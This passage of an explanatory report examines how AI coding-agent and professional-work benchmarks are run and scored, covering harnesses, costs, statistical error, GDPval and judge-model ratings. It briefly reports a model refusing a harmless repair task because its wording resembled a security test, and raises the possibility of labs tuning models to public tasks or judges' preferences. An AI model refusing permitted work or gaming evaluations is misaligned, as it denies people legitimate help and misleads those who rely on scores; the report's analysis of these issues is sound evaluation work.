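Costs vary much more. Runta's median cost per task ranged from $1.05 to $18.34 for that one model. Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times, while pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points. An agent resends its whole history at every step. Providers charge much less for text stored (cached) from the previous step, so a harness that fails to use the cache quickly gets expensive. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different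 Results*, estimated that one job on one hosted model would cost $0.08 in a small harness called pi and $1.86 in Claude Code, mostly for this reason.

### A shared harness or each company's own product

Running different models in a shared minimal harness shows how well they work with the same tools, which is what a researcher comparing models wants to know. A company choosing a subscription wants to know what a customer would get, so it needs results from each model running in its maker's product.

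A shared harness can still favor models that trained on similar tools. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on the records of one harness lost up to 29 points in another. But there is little sign that the big laboratories' own harnesses give their models a large advantage. Arjmandi ran 80 private tasks in each laboratory's harness and in an independent one. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in the independent one, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's and 54.4% in the independent one. With so few tasks, an advantage of five points could easily have gone unnoticed.

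Some comparisons mix the two approaches. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code at maximum reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Argon in mini-SWE-agent at high effort. It discloses both settings, but the gap between the two scores doesn't measure how the models compare with equal tools or how the two companies' products compare.

### The Coding Agent Index

Each row of Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index scores a specific combination of model, harness and settings. According to the *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the score in the current version (2.1) is the plain average of the results on FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and SWE-Atlas-QnA, with three attempts at every task.

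Scale AI's SWE-Atlas-QnA has 124 questions about how existing code works. The agent traces the code through a repository and explains what it does. A judge model checks the explanation against a rubric of about ten items, and the agent fails the task if it misses any of them. Because the three benchmarks have equal weight, each of Terminal-Bench's 66 tasks counts twice as much as each of FrontierCode's 132.

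*Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra in Codex scored 67, about the same as Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, at less than half the cost per task. Fable 5.1 led with 70. The cost per task is the average bill at the provider's prices per token. Astra's list price matched the one Anthropic had announced for Fable 5, $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, and Artificial Analysis attributes the saving to Astra using fewer tokens.

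The index can't show whether Astra's saving comes from the model or the harness. Most of it probably comes from the model, because with Claude Opus 5.5, Liu and Han measured $0.42 per attempt in Claude Code and $0.39 in each of the other two harnesses. Claude Code was by far the most expensive harness in Runta's test, but that test used a Chinese model.

The score of 67 comes from an older version of the index, which used DeepSWE where the current version uses FrontierCode. Artificial Analysis published eight versions between May and November 2026, and scores from different versions can't be compared.

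### Reasoning effort and the best setting

Most leading models have a reasoning-effort setting, with levels such as medium, high and max, that controls how much they think before and between actions. More thinking uses more tokens, costs more and takes longer. Companies don't share a common scale for these levels, so one company's "high" may involve more thinking than another's "max".

Rankings usually feature each model's strongest setting. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the fifth version of its general index, it put Claude Opus 5.5 (max) first at 58, with GPT-6 Astra (max) at 57 and Gemini 4 Argon (high) at 50. These scores measure what a model can do when cost hardly matters. Many people use cheaper settings, where the order can differ. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 had the highest FrontierCode score of any leading model even at medium effort.

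More thinking doesn't always raise the score. When Liu and Han turned off Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's thinking, the model lost 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but gained 2 in Claude Code and 3 in OpenCode. Those gains amount to one or two tasks out of 45, so thinking seems to have made no clear difference in the two larger harnesses.

Picking the best setting after seeing the results also inflates a score slightly. Suppose a model performs equally well at five effort levels and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the five results will be, on average, about 1.7 points above the model's true average score.

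### When safeguards change the answer

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable 5 with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier detects one of these, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and only selected organisations can use it.

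R&D World, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. It attributes the gap to Fable 5 sometimes switching mid-task to Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7%. On SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified, which consist mostly of ordinary repairs, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored within half a point of each other. The 3.7-point gap on Terminal-Bench amounts to only about three of its 89 tasks, so chance may have made it larger or smaller than the switching alone would.

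The Coding Agent Index scores an attempt as usual even if a second model finishes it. This matches what a customer would get, but it credits Fable 5 with some of Opus 4.8's work. If the provider blocks the task entirely, Artificial Analysis retries it up to ten times and then gives it a zero.

A model can also refuse a task because of harmless wording. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, reported that Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a repair task worded like a security test report. Fable 5.1 fixed every problem listed in the task.

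### How far chance can move a score

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of their setups ten times on SWE-bench Verified. A setup's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent's scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. Setting the model to always choose its most likely next token did not remove the variation, because the software that runs large models introduces small differences. Two runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their text. The models were weak by current standards, but a small gap between two scores can still be due to chance.

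There is a simple formula for the uncertainty of a pass rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger supply of similar tasks. With one attempt at each of n tasks and a pass rate p, the standard error, or typical distance between the measured rate and the rate over the whole supply, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a 60% score on 66 tasks, the number in Terminal-Bench 4.0, is √(0.24/66), or 6.0 percentage points. For an 80% score on the 731 tasks in the public set of SWE-bench Pro, it is 1.5 points. The true rate lies within two standard errors of the score about 95% of the time, so a 60% score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is consistent with a true rate between 48% and 72%.

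Repeated attempts reduce only part of this. Let xᵢ be the model's chance of passing task i. With K attempts per task,

SE = √((V_tasks + V_repeats / K) / n)

where V_tasks is the variance of xᵢ across tasks and V_repeats is the average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ). Two attempts at a task disagree with probability 2xᵢ(1 − xᵢ), so Liu and Han's figure of 13% for plain reruns implies that V_repeats is about 0.065. At a 60% pass rate the two variances add up to 0.24, which leaves 0.175 for V_tasks. Three attempts at each of 66 tasks would therefore lower the standard error from 6.0 points only to 5.5, and no number of attempts would get it below 5.1. The rest depends on which tasks the benchmark happens to contain.

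When two scores come from exactly the same tasks, V_tasks doesn't affect the comparison. The average of three runs on 66 tasks then has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the difference between two such averages has one of about 2.6. Kimi K3.1 Pro's two scores are 6.3 points apart. If Kimi's results vary about as much as those Liu and Han measured, and both testers averaged three runs, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A different harness, setting or machine probably contributed.

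The uncertainty in a score can be larger than the formula gives, because tasks are often related. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. On SWE-bench Verified, a model that works well with Django code does better on many tasks at once.

### Comparing two models task by task

Two models that take the same test tend to pass the same tasks, so comparing their results task by task gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. Suppose model A passes 42 of 66 tasks and model B passes 38, a lead of 6 percentage points for A. If they had taken separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be 8.5 points. But suppose they took the same test, and both passed 36 of the tasks, A alone passed six and B alone passed two. The 58 tasks on which their results match don't show which model is better, and the standard error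 falls to 4.2 points.

The lead still isn't convincing, because a fair coin tossed eight times would split 6–2 or more unevenly 29% of the time. On a benchmark 11 times as large with the same proportions, the split would be 66–22, which would almost never happen by chance. Making this kind of comparison requires each model's result on every task, not just two published percentages.

A sharper test can still give a misleading result if each model runs only once. In Liu and Han's first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. With both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

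### A bigger machine can raise the score

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment from early 2026 in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model and harness under six settings for memory and processing power. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the loosest had no cap. The score was 6 points higher under the loosest setting than under the strictest.

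Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. The share of tasks lost to crashes fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because most of those attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond three times, the agent began to solve tasks it could not solve before. For example, in a task that involves fitting a statistical model, some models start by installing a large set of standard Python packages. This works with plenty of memory, but otherwise the machine runs out before the model has written any code. A model that does the mathematics in plain Python succeeds even when memory is limited.

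SWE-bench tasks need less memory, and giving them five times as much raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads smaller than three points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. That threshold is lenient for Terminal-Bench 4.0, where three points equals two tasks.

### What a published score needs to state

Readers can compare scores only when testers report the benchmark's version and the number of tasks they ran. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for its o3 and o4-mini models because of technical problems. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would score 66.8% on the full set if it failed the other 23.

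The harness also determines what the agent can access. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro with and without access to each project's later history and the open internet. The model scored 87.1% with access and 73.0% without. Anthropic reported 69.2% for the same model.

A complete description of a score includes the harness's version number, because popular harnesses change more than once a day. It also includes the effort setting, the limits on time, memory and money, the number of attempts, the standard error, the cost per task, and the share of attempts that a safeguard blocked or passed to another model. An invented entry might read: "Model X in Claude Code 2.1.280, high effort; Terminal-Bench 4.1, all 66 tasks, three attempts each; eight hours per task, three times the recommended memory, internet allowed; 2% of attempts blocked, none passed to another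 model; 60% ± 5.5 (standard error), $2.10 per task."

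## GDPval and other evaluations that laboratories build themselves

In OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, professionals compare a model's work in their field with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. Their judgment is needed because a hidden test can check whether a function returns the right number, but not whether an experienced nurse would approve a care plan. A version of the study, *GDPval* by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

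### How OpenAI chose the occupations

GDPval covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP), including manufacturing, government, finance and health care. In each sector, it includes the five occupations with the highest total wages among those that consist mainly of computer work. Retail contributes only four, which brings the total to 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

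To decide which occupations counted as computer work, the team used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. GPT-4o labelled each task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency, were digital. This threshold is low enough to include registered nurses, recreation workers and police supervisors, though GDPval covers only the work they do at a computer.

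The researchers checked the labels against an established economic classification of work. As expected, the digital share rose with non-routine thinking and fell with manual and routine work. They also matched the finished tasks to O*NET's lists. The public tasks cover 26 of 41 broad work activities but only 208 of 1,470 specific occupational tasks, about one in seven.

### The experts and their tasks

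The experts who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. About one in ten applicants passed the screening. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable that the expert produced for it. A 2026 poster by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, also called *GDPval*, includes an example from a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The model receives a list of steps and a file of screenshots, and has to turn them into a branded PDF guide to booking accommodation for new members.

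An OpenAI model screened every task for obvious problems, and then at least three people reviewed each one. One of them, from the task's occupation, confirmed that a colleague could complete the task with the material provided. Tasks went through five human reviews on average, with revisions in between. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI has published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five for each occupation.

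The median task in the full set takes four hours by the experts' own estimates, which reviewers checked. The mean is 8.6 hours because a few tasks are very long, including one of 605 hours.

### Blind comparisons and the win-or-tie rate

Graders from the task's occupation see the request, the reference files and two unlabelled deliverables, and decide which is better or whether they are equally good. One comparison takes more than an hour. For the first results, each model attempted each of the 220 public tasks three times and three experts graded every attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Some graders may have guessed which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

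OpenAI's main measure is the win-or-tie rate:

win-or-tie rate = (wins + ties) / comparisons

Suppose a model wins 35 of 100 comparisons with a human expert, ties 25 and loses 40. Its win-or-tie rate is 60%, although it loses more often than it wins. The expert's win-or-tie rate is 65%. The model would score 47.5% if ties counted as half a win, and 35% if they counted for nothing.

If a share t of comparisons are ties, two equally good workers will each have a win-or-tie rate of 50% + t/2, which is 62.5% when 25% of comparisons are ties. The poster's "parity line" of 50% is therefore below the rate at which a model equals an expert when there are ties.

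### The first results and the reasons models lost

Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate, at 47.6%. GPT-5 had 38.8%, according to the news site CoinGeek. Both therefore lost more than half of their comparisons. Models did best on tasks of up to two hours, and their rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

Claude did better than GPT-5 on every file type except plain text. The Decoder suggests that graders may have preferred Claude's work for its neat formatting even when the content was no better. Layout is part of professional work, but a grader notices a badly laid-out slide sooner than a wrong figure in a spreadsheet.

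Patwardhan and colleagues had a model sort the graders' written reasons into types of fault. The table adds up their narrower categories and shows the totals as shares of all the work the graders assessed.

| Fault | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Bad formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
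| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

GPT-5's recorded faults add up to about 18%, but it lost about 61% of its comparisons. According to the first version of the paper, from October 2025, the team left the label blank when a grader's reasons were unclear. Most losses therefore have no recorded fault, so the low figures for factual errors don't show that the models rarely made them.

A second group of experts rated how bad GPT-5's losing work was. They called about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Another 26% or so was unfit for use. About 48% was acceptable but weaker than the expert's version, and in the remaining 23% the raters thought GPT-5 should have won. By these figures, roughly one in 55 of all GPT-5's deliverables, including those that didn't lose, was catastrophic. Nobody rated the experts'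 work this way, so there is no human rate for comparison.

Higher reasoning effort raised the win-or-tie rate by up to 6.1 points for GPT-5 and 4.3 for o3. Patwardhan and colleagues also told GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and look at them before submitting, and the share of runs in which it inspected its work rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and the share of slide decks with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The researchers credit prompting with a gain of five points, though they also let the model fetch web pages and had GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts. At least some of that gain came from tidier files rather than better professional judgment.

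### How often graders agree

When two experts graded the same deliverable, they agreed 71% of the time, with half credit for cases where one called a tie and the other picked a winner. OpenAI also built an automatic grader from GPT-5, and its grades agreed with the experts' 66% of the time.

Raw agreement is a weak test here, even though those two figures look close. Experts preferred the human's work to GPT-5's in about 61% of comparisons, so a grader that always chose the human would agree with them at least that often. For GPT-4o, which had a win-or-tie rate of 12.5%, the same grader would agree at least 87% of the time. Averaged over GPT-4o, o4-mini, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, it would score about 67%, slightly more than OpenAI's actual grader.

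The automatic grader also agreed least with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because models tend to favour their own output. OpenAI recommends human graders and does not treat the automatic one as a full substitute. Disagreement among the human graders affects the result on any single task more than it affects a model's average, which combines nearly 2,000 verdicts.

### From 48% to 85% in seven months

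| Date | OpenAI model | Win-or-tie rate | Other companies' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 38.8% | Claude Opus 4.1, 47.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | – |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | Claude Opus 4.7, 80.3%; Gemini 3.1 Pro, 67.3% |

The April scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026). GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons, which is high enough that how ties are counted no longer decides who is ahead. The experts won the other 15.1%, so GPT-5.5 won more often than it lost unless about 70% or more of all comparisons were ties.

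The smaller differences between scores are weaker evidence that one model is better than another. GPT-5.4 scored 83.0%, and the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, which is also below the standard GPT-5.5. If OpenAI used the 220 public tasks again, the standard error of a score near 85% could be as much as 2.4 points.

It is also unclear how much of the rise since September comes from changes in method. OpenAI said that human experts judged GPT-5.2, but its April announcement doesn't say who the graders were, how many there were or which tasks they used. Part of the rise could also come from training aimed at this kind of task, since OpenAI had already shown that it could train a model to do better on GDPval. In an August 2026 update to a system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), OpenAI warned that scores from older cards generally can't be compared directly with newer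 ones because graders and datasets change. That warning was about other tests, but it applies here too.

OpenAI then stopped reporting the measure in its main release tables. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) instead reported GDPval-AA, an outside version that replaces the human graders with a judge model. The September tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* include neither measure. One possible reason is that a rate near 85% leaves little room for improvement, especially when graders often disagree.

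### Does a model save an expert time?

When OpenAI launched GDPval, it said that models could complete the tasks about 100 times faster and cheaper than experts, counting only the model's running time and price. In the GDPval paper, Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated the time and cost when someone has to check the result.

On average, an expert needs 404 minutes for a task, at a cost of $361. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and cost less than a dollar. Reviewing its work took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86. Suppose the expert gives the model one try, reviews the result and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough. If w is the chance that the work is good enough, then

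expected time = model time + review time + (1 − w) × expert time

For GPT-5, w is 0.39, so this is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The expert works 1.12 times as fast with the model as without it, rather than 90 times as fast. The same calculation for cost gives a factor of 1.18 instead of 474.

| Model | w | Speed-up with no review | One try, then redo | Retry until good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
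| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

With GPT-4o, the expert would have been better off working alone. At GPT-5's speed, trying a model once saves time only if its work is good enough more than about 28% of the time.

A success rate of 84.9% would raise the speed-up to about 2.3 times, if the model's running time and the review time stayed the same. A model that never failed would reach only 3.6 times, because the review would still take 109 minutes. Any further speed-up would have to come from reviewing the work faster or reviewing less of it.

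The speed-up also depends heavily on what counts as "good enough". The researchers define w as the share of comparisons that the model wins, but their 39.0% for GPT-5 almost exactly matches its win-or-tie rate, so they seem to have also counted ties. Under that standard, the expert discards work that is usable but slightly worse than a colleague's. If the expert kept everything except work rated bad or catastrophic, w for GPT-5 would rise to about 82% and the speed-up to about 2.2.

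The retry column is the least reliable because it assumes that every new attempt has the same 39% chance of success. If the model could always do 39% of the tasks and never the rest, the user would keep retrying most tasks forever. In practice, the user would also improve the instructions after a failure and review the next attempt more quickly, which Patwardhan and colleagues note would help the model.

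All these calculations assume that the reviewer catches every bad result. The researchers acknowledge that they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which in some fields could outweigh many hours saved. The calculations also leave out the review that an expert's own work would normally get, which makes the savings from AI look smaller.

### What GDPval leaves out

Every GDPval task is a single request with a single answer. A lawyer would normally revise a brief after hearing from the client, and might first have to work out whether the client needs one. GDPval also excludes work that depends on unwritten knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or conversations with colleagues.

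The requests contain far more detail than many managers would give. But the expert graders rated 89% of the tasks as well specified by the standards of their occupation, so they didn't find most of the instructions unusually detailed.

To see how much the detail mattered, the team wrote a second version with requests 42% as long as the originals. These left out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the public tasks, so its scores aren't comparable with the main results, and it tested only one model, which newer ones have long since overtaken. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better at filling routine gaps and at asking a question when the answer would change the result, but a model gets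 no credit for a good question in a single-shot test.

### Internal tests with unpublished tasks

OpenAI has disclosed much less about the other professional tests it has built. The table shows seven tests that OpenAI marked as internal in three 2026 releases, and compares each new model with its predecessor.

| Release | Internal test | New model | Predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | Long coding tasks (Expert-SWE) | 73.1% | 68.5% |
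| GPT-5.5 (April) | Investment-banking models | 88.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Management consulting | 43.2% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Debugging AI research | 68.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Design | 50.0% | 47.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Data science | 40.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Database migration | 63.9% | 42.7% |

The new model is ahead in every row. None of the seven tests appears in more than one of the three releases, so readers can't follow results on any of them over time. OpenAI may have had good reasons to replace the tests, but it also chose which results to publish.

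OpenAI gives a median human time of 20 hours for Expert-SWE. The announcements don't state the number of tasks, the grading method or a human score for any of the seven evaluations. It is therefore unclear whether 43.2% in management consulting is the share of tasks completed or of rubric points earned.

The RSI Index is similarly hard to interpret. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The index combines tests such as speeding up training and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%, yet OpenAI judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that none of the new models had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The scores show progress between the two models, but they alone don't show how close either is to doing a researcher's job.

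The results of these tests don't always favor OpenAI. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on data science and database migration, although OpenAI published those results only after GPT-6 Astra had beaten both models.

Anthropic's system cards report some results from altered versions of public tests. According to OpenAI's notes on its GPT-6 Astra results, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading for OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and made three changes to BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design. For OSWorld, OpenAI compared its model with Claude scores from the official version. For BenchCAD, it used scores from Anthropic's altered version, comparing Fable 5.1's 84.3% with GPT-6 Astra's 95.9%. When only one laboratory changes a test, its scores are no longer comparable with everyone else's, even if the changes are sound, as they were when Anthropic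 found real faults in CORE-Bench.

### Tests run by customers

Companies that buy these models also test them, and OpenAI quotes some of the results in its announcements. The trading firm Jane Street said that GPT-6 Astra led on its internal programming benchmarks. Lovable, whose software builds apps from written descriptions, reported that GPT-5.6 needed about 25% fewer steps and 35–48% fewer tool calls than the previous model.

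The customers OpenAI quotes know what good work looks like in their field, and their tasks are unlikely to be in any model's training data. They also have a reason to judge the models accurately, because they pay for the one they choose. But most of the quotations give no tasks or scores, and OpenAI selects them, so less favourable reports have to come from elsewhere. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that early testers saw unproductive loops and tasks that ended too soon, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI believes that some of those testers had missed last-minute improvements.

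### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Keeping test tasks secret lets a laboratory include confidential material and keeps the tasks out of training data. That protection is incomplete because the people who build the test may work alongside those who train the model, and training on similar tasks would raise the score even if no answers leaked.

Outsiders can't audit OpenAI's consulting or banking tests the way OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro. It is also harder for them to find out why a score changed. On Agents' Last Exam, a public test of long professional tasks, OpenAI reported a score of 40.5% for Claude Fable 5 in its July release and 48.7% in its September release. Different settings may explain the gap, and other testers can run the benchmark to find out. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on OpenAI's internal chemistry test fell from 48.3% to 47.4% between the same two releases, but outsiders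 can't run that test to find out why.

An outside organisation can hold the tasks and run the tests, as ARC Prize does with ARC-AGI-3, which puts models in unfamiliar game-like environments. OpenAI's release table gives GPT-6 Astra 99.9% on that test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms that score for a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, but reports 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, a score that OpenAI's table does not include.

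To be independent, an outside tester would need the right to publish without the laboratory's approval, as well as access. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication.

GDPval would suit this arrangement because 1,100 of its tasks remain unpublished. An independent group could have experts grade the same models' work on the 220 public tasks and on a sample of the unpublished ones. A much lower score on the unpublished tasks would suggest that developers had tuned their models to the public set.

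## Replacing human graders with judge models and ratings

Having experts compare deliverables, as OpenAI did for GDPval, is too slow for Artificial Analysis, which tests nearly every new model. In January 2026 the firm introduced GDPval-AA, which keeps OpenAI's 220 public tasks but uses judge models to compare the results. By April it had 339 entries, according to Doroshenko's newsletter. At OpenAI's 1,980 comparisons per model, experts would have needed more than 670,000 hours to grade all the entries.

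### From request to verdict

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* shows one task in full. A touring band needs a one-page stage plan to send to venues. The plan must show every amplifier, microphone and monitor speaker, and include numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The request describes what each of the five musicians needs, including a bass player who also plays the accordion.

Every model runs in the same harness, Stirrup. The model gets an isolated computer containing the task's files, where it can run commands, search the web and read web pages. It has up to 250 turns, each consisting of one reply and any tool calls in it. At the end, it names the files to submit, or gives up and states a reason.

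A judge model then receives the request, the reference files and two models' submissions, labelled A and B at random. It gets documents both as text and as images, so it can assess the layout. One judge from a panel of three (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5) decides each comparison. Tasks with audio or video always go to Gemini.

These ratings compare models with each other rather than with a human expert, so a model can win even if its work isn't good enough to use.

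Artificial Analysis first compares each model with a wide range of others. It then mostly pairs models with similar ratings, because comparing a strong model with a very weak one gives a predictable result and adds little information.

### Turning verdicts into ratings

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each competitor has a single strength, s, and that the chance of A beating B depends only on their two strengths:

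P(A beats B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

A program finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely, counting a tie as half a win for each side. The Elo scale, familiar from chess, expresses the same model in larger numbers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If A's rating is 80 points higher than B's, the exponent is −0.2, and 1 / (1 + 0.63) is about 0.61, so A should win about 61 of 100 comparisons. If B is also 80 points ahead of C, the formula predicts that A will beat C 72% of the time, even if A and C are never compared directly. Evaluators can therefore rank hundreds of models without comparing every pair. But this method assumes that one number can describe a model's work, although a model may be better than its rival at memos and worse at spreadsheets.

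The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 to every rating would not change its predictions. The scale therefore needs one fixed point, called the anchor.

In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a rating of 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, and a 10-point lead implies winning only 51% of comparisons, so the order of these three means very little.

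### What an unreliable judge does to a gap

Judges sometimes prefer the worse submission. The Crowd-BT model, which Artificial Analysis now uses, allows for this with a reliability term, q, for the judge. If p is the Bradley–Terry chance that A beats B, then

P(judge picks A) = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

A judge with a q of 1 makes no such mistakes, and one with a q of 0.5 does no better than chance. The table shows what happens when q is 0.9 and the ratings come from the plain Bradley–Terry model, which does not account for the judge's mistakes.

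| True gap | Win rate with a perfect judge | Win rate with q = 0.9 | Gap that plain Bradley–Terry would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 points | 61% | 59% | 64 points |
| 200 points | 76% | 71% | 154 points |
| 400 points | 91% | 83% | 272 points |

An unreliable judge makes models look more alike than they are, especially when the gap between them is large. Crowd-BT corrects for this. When q is 0.9, a win rate that gives an 80-point lead under plain Bradley–Terry gives a lead of about 101 points under Crowd-BT.

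In the general form of Crowd-BT, each judge has its own q, so reliable judges count for more. Artificial Analysis estimates q from past GDPval-AA judgments. The correction works only for random mistakes, so no value of q will remove a consistent bias, such as a judge always favouring colourful charts.

### Three versions and three scales

| Version | Introduced | Judge | Anchor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) |
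|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2026 | One Gemini model | An earlier baseline | 1890 | 1769 |
| 2 | June 2026 | Panel of three models | Human work at 1000 | 1638 | 1531 |
| 2.1 | September 2026 | Panel of three newer models | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) at 1600 | – | – |

The version 1 ratings come from an archived copy of Artificial Analysis' ranking from early June. The version 2 ratings come from Artificial Analysis (2026), which announced the change two weeks later. Both models' ratings fell by roughly 250 points, mostly because the anchor had moved. Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 narrowed only slightly, from 121 points to 107.

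Subtracting 250 points would still not make the versions comparable. Version 2 used different judges. It also raised the limit from 100 turns to 250 and gave agents more software, which may have changed the work that models submitted. Version 2.1 then adopted Crowd-BT, which stretches the gaps between ratings. Claude Fable 5.1's rating of 1767 on version 2.1 therefore does not show that it is worse than Claude Fable 5, which was rated 1818 on version 2.

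A rating needs a date as well as a version number, because the scoring can change within a version. In September, Artificial Analysis re-anchored version 2 and later replaced all three of its judges, both before introducing version 2.1.

The ratings in version 2 are hard to believe, although its human anchor seemed to restore the comparison that GDPval was built for. Fable 5's rating of 1818 implies that its work would beat a human expert's 99% of the time, and GPT-5.5's 1531 implies 96%. In OpenAI's own results from April, GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons with experts. Even if all of those were wins, that rate would give it a rating of only about 1300, 300 points above the human level.

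Some of the difference may come from the harness or the effort setting, and some from chaining comparisons, since small errors add up over a gap of 500 points. Judge models may also rate the work of other models more highly than experts do. The announcement doesn't explain how Artificial Analysis placed human work on the scale, so outsiders can't tell which of these matters most. Version 2.1 avoids the problem by using a model as its anchor, but its ratings no longer show how models compare with human work.

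### Mollick's objections

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who studies AI, criticised version 2 on the day Artificial Analysis announced it. According to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026), he objected to AI models judging other models on public questions and to the unclear human rating. He had also criticised version 1 in April, when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge; gentic.news quotes him as arguing that the benchmark "tells us nothing".

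The point about the human rating seems right, and the objection to public tasks is fair. But leaked answers matter less here than on SWE-bench, where a model can memorize the exact fix for a Django bug, because a stage plan has no single correct version. The greater risk is that a lab could train its model on the 220 tasks, using the judges that Artificial Analysis names, until the model produced work those judges prefer.

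The strength of the objection to AI judges depends on how well they agree with experts. The closest measurement is of OpenAI's GPT-5 grader, which agreed with experts about as often as it would have by always choosing the human's work. That gives little reason to trust a single verdict. An average of hundreds of verdicts could still rank models correctly if the judge's mistakes don't consistently favour the same models.

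### Measured and possible biases

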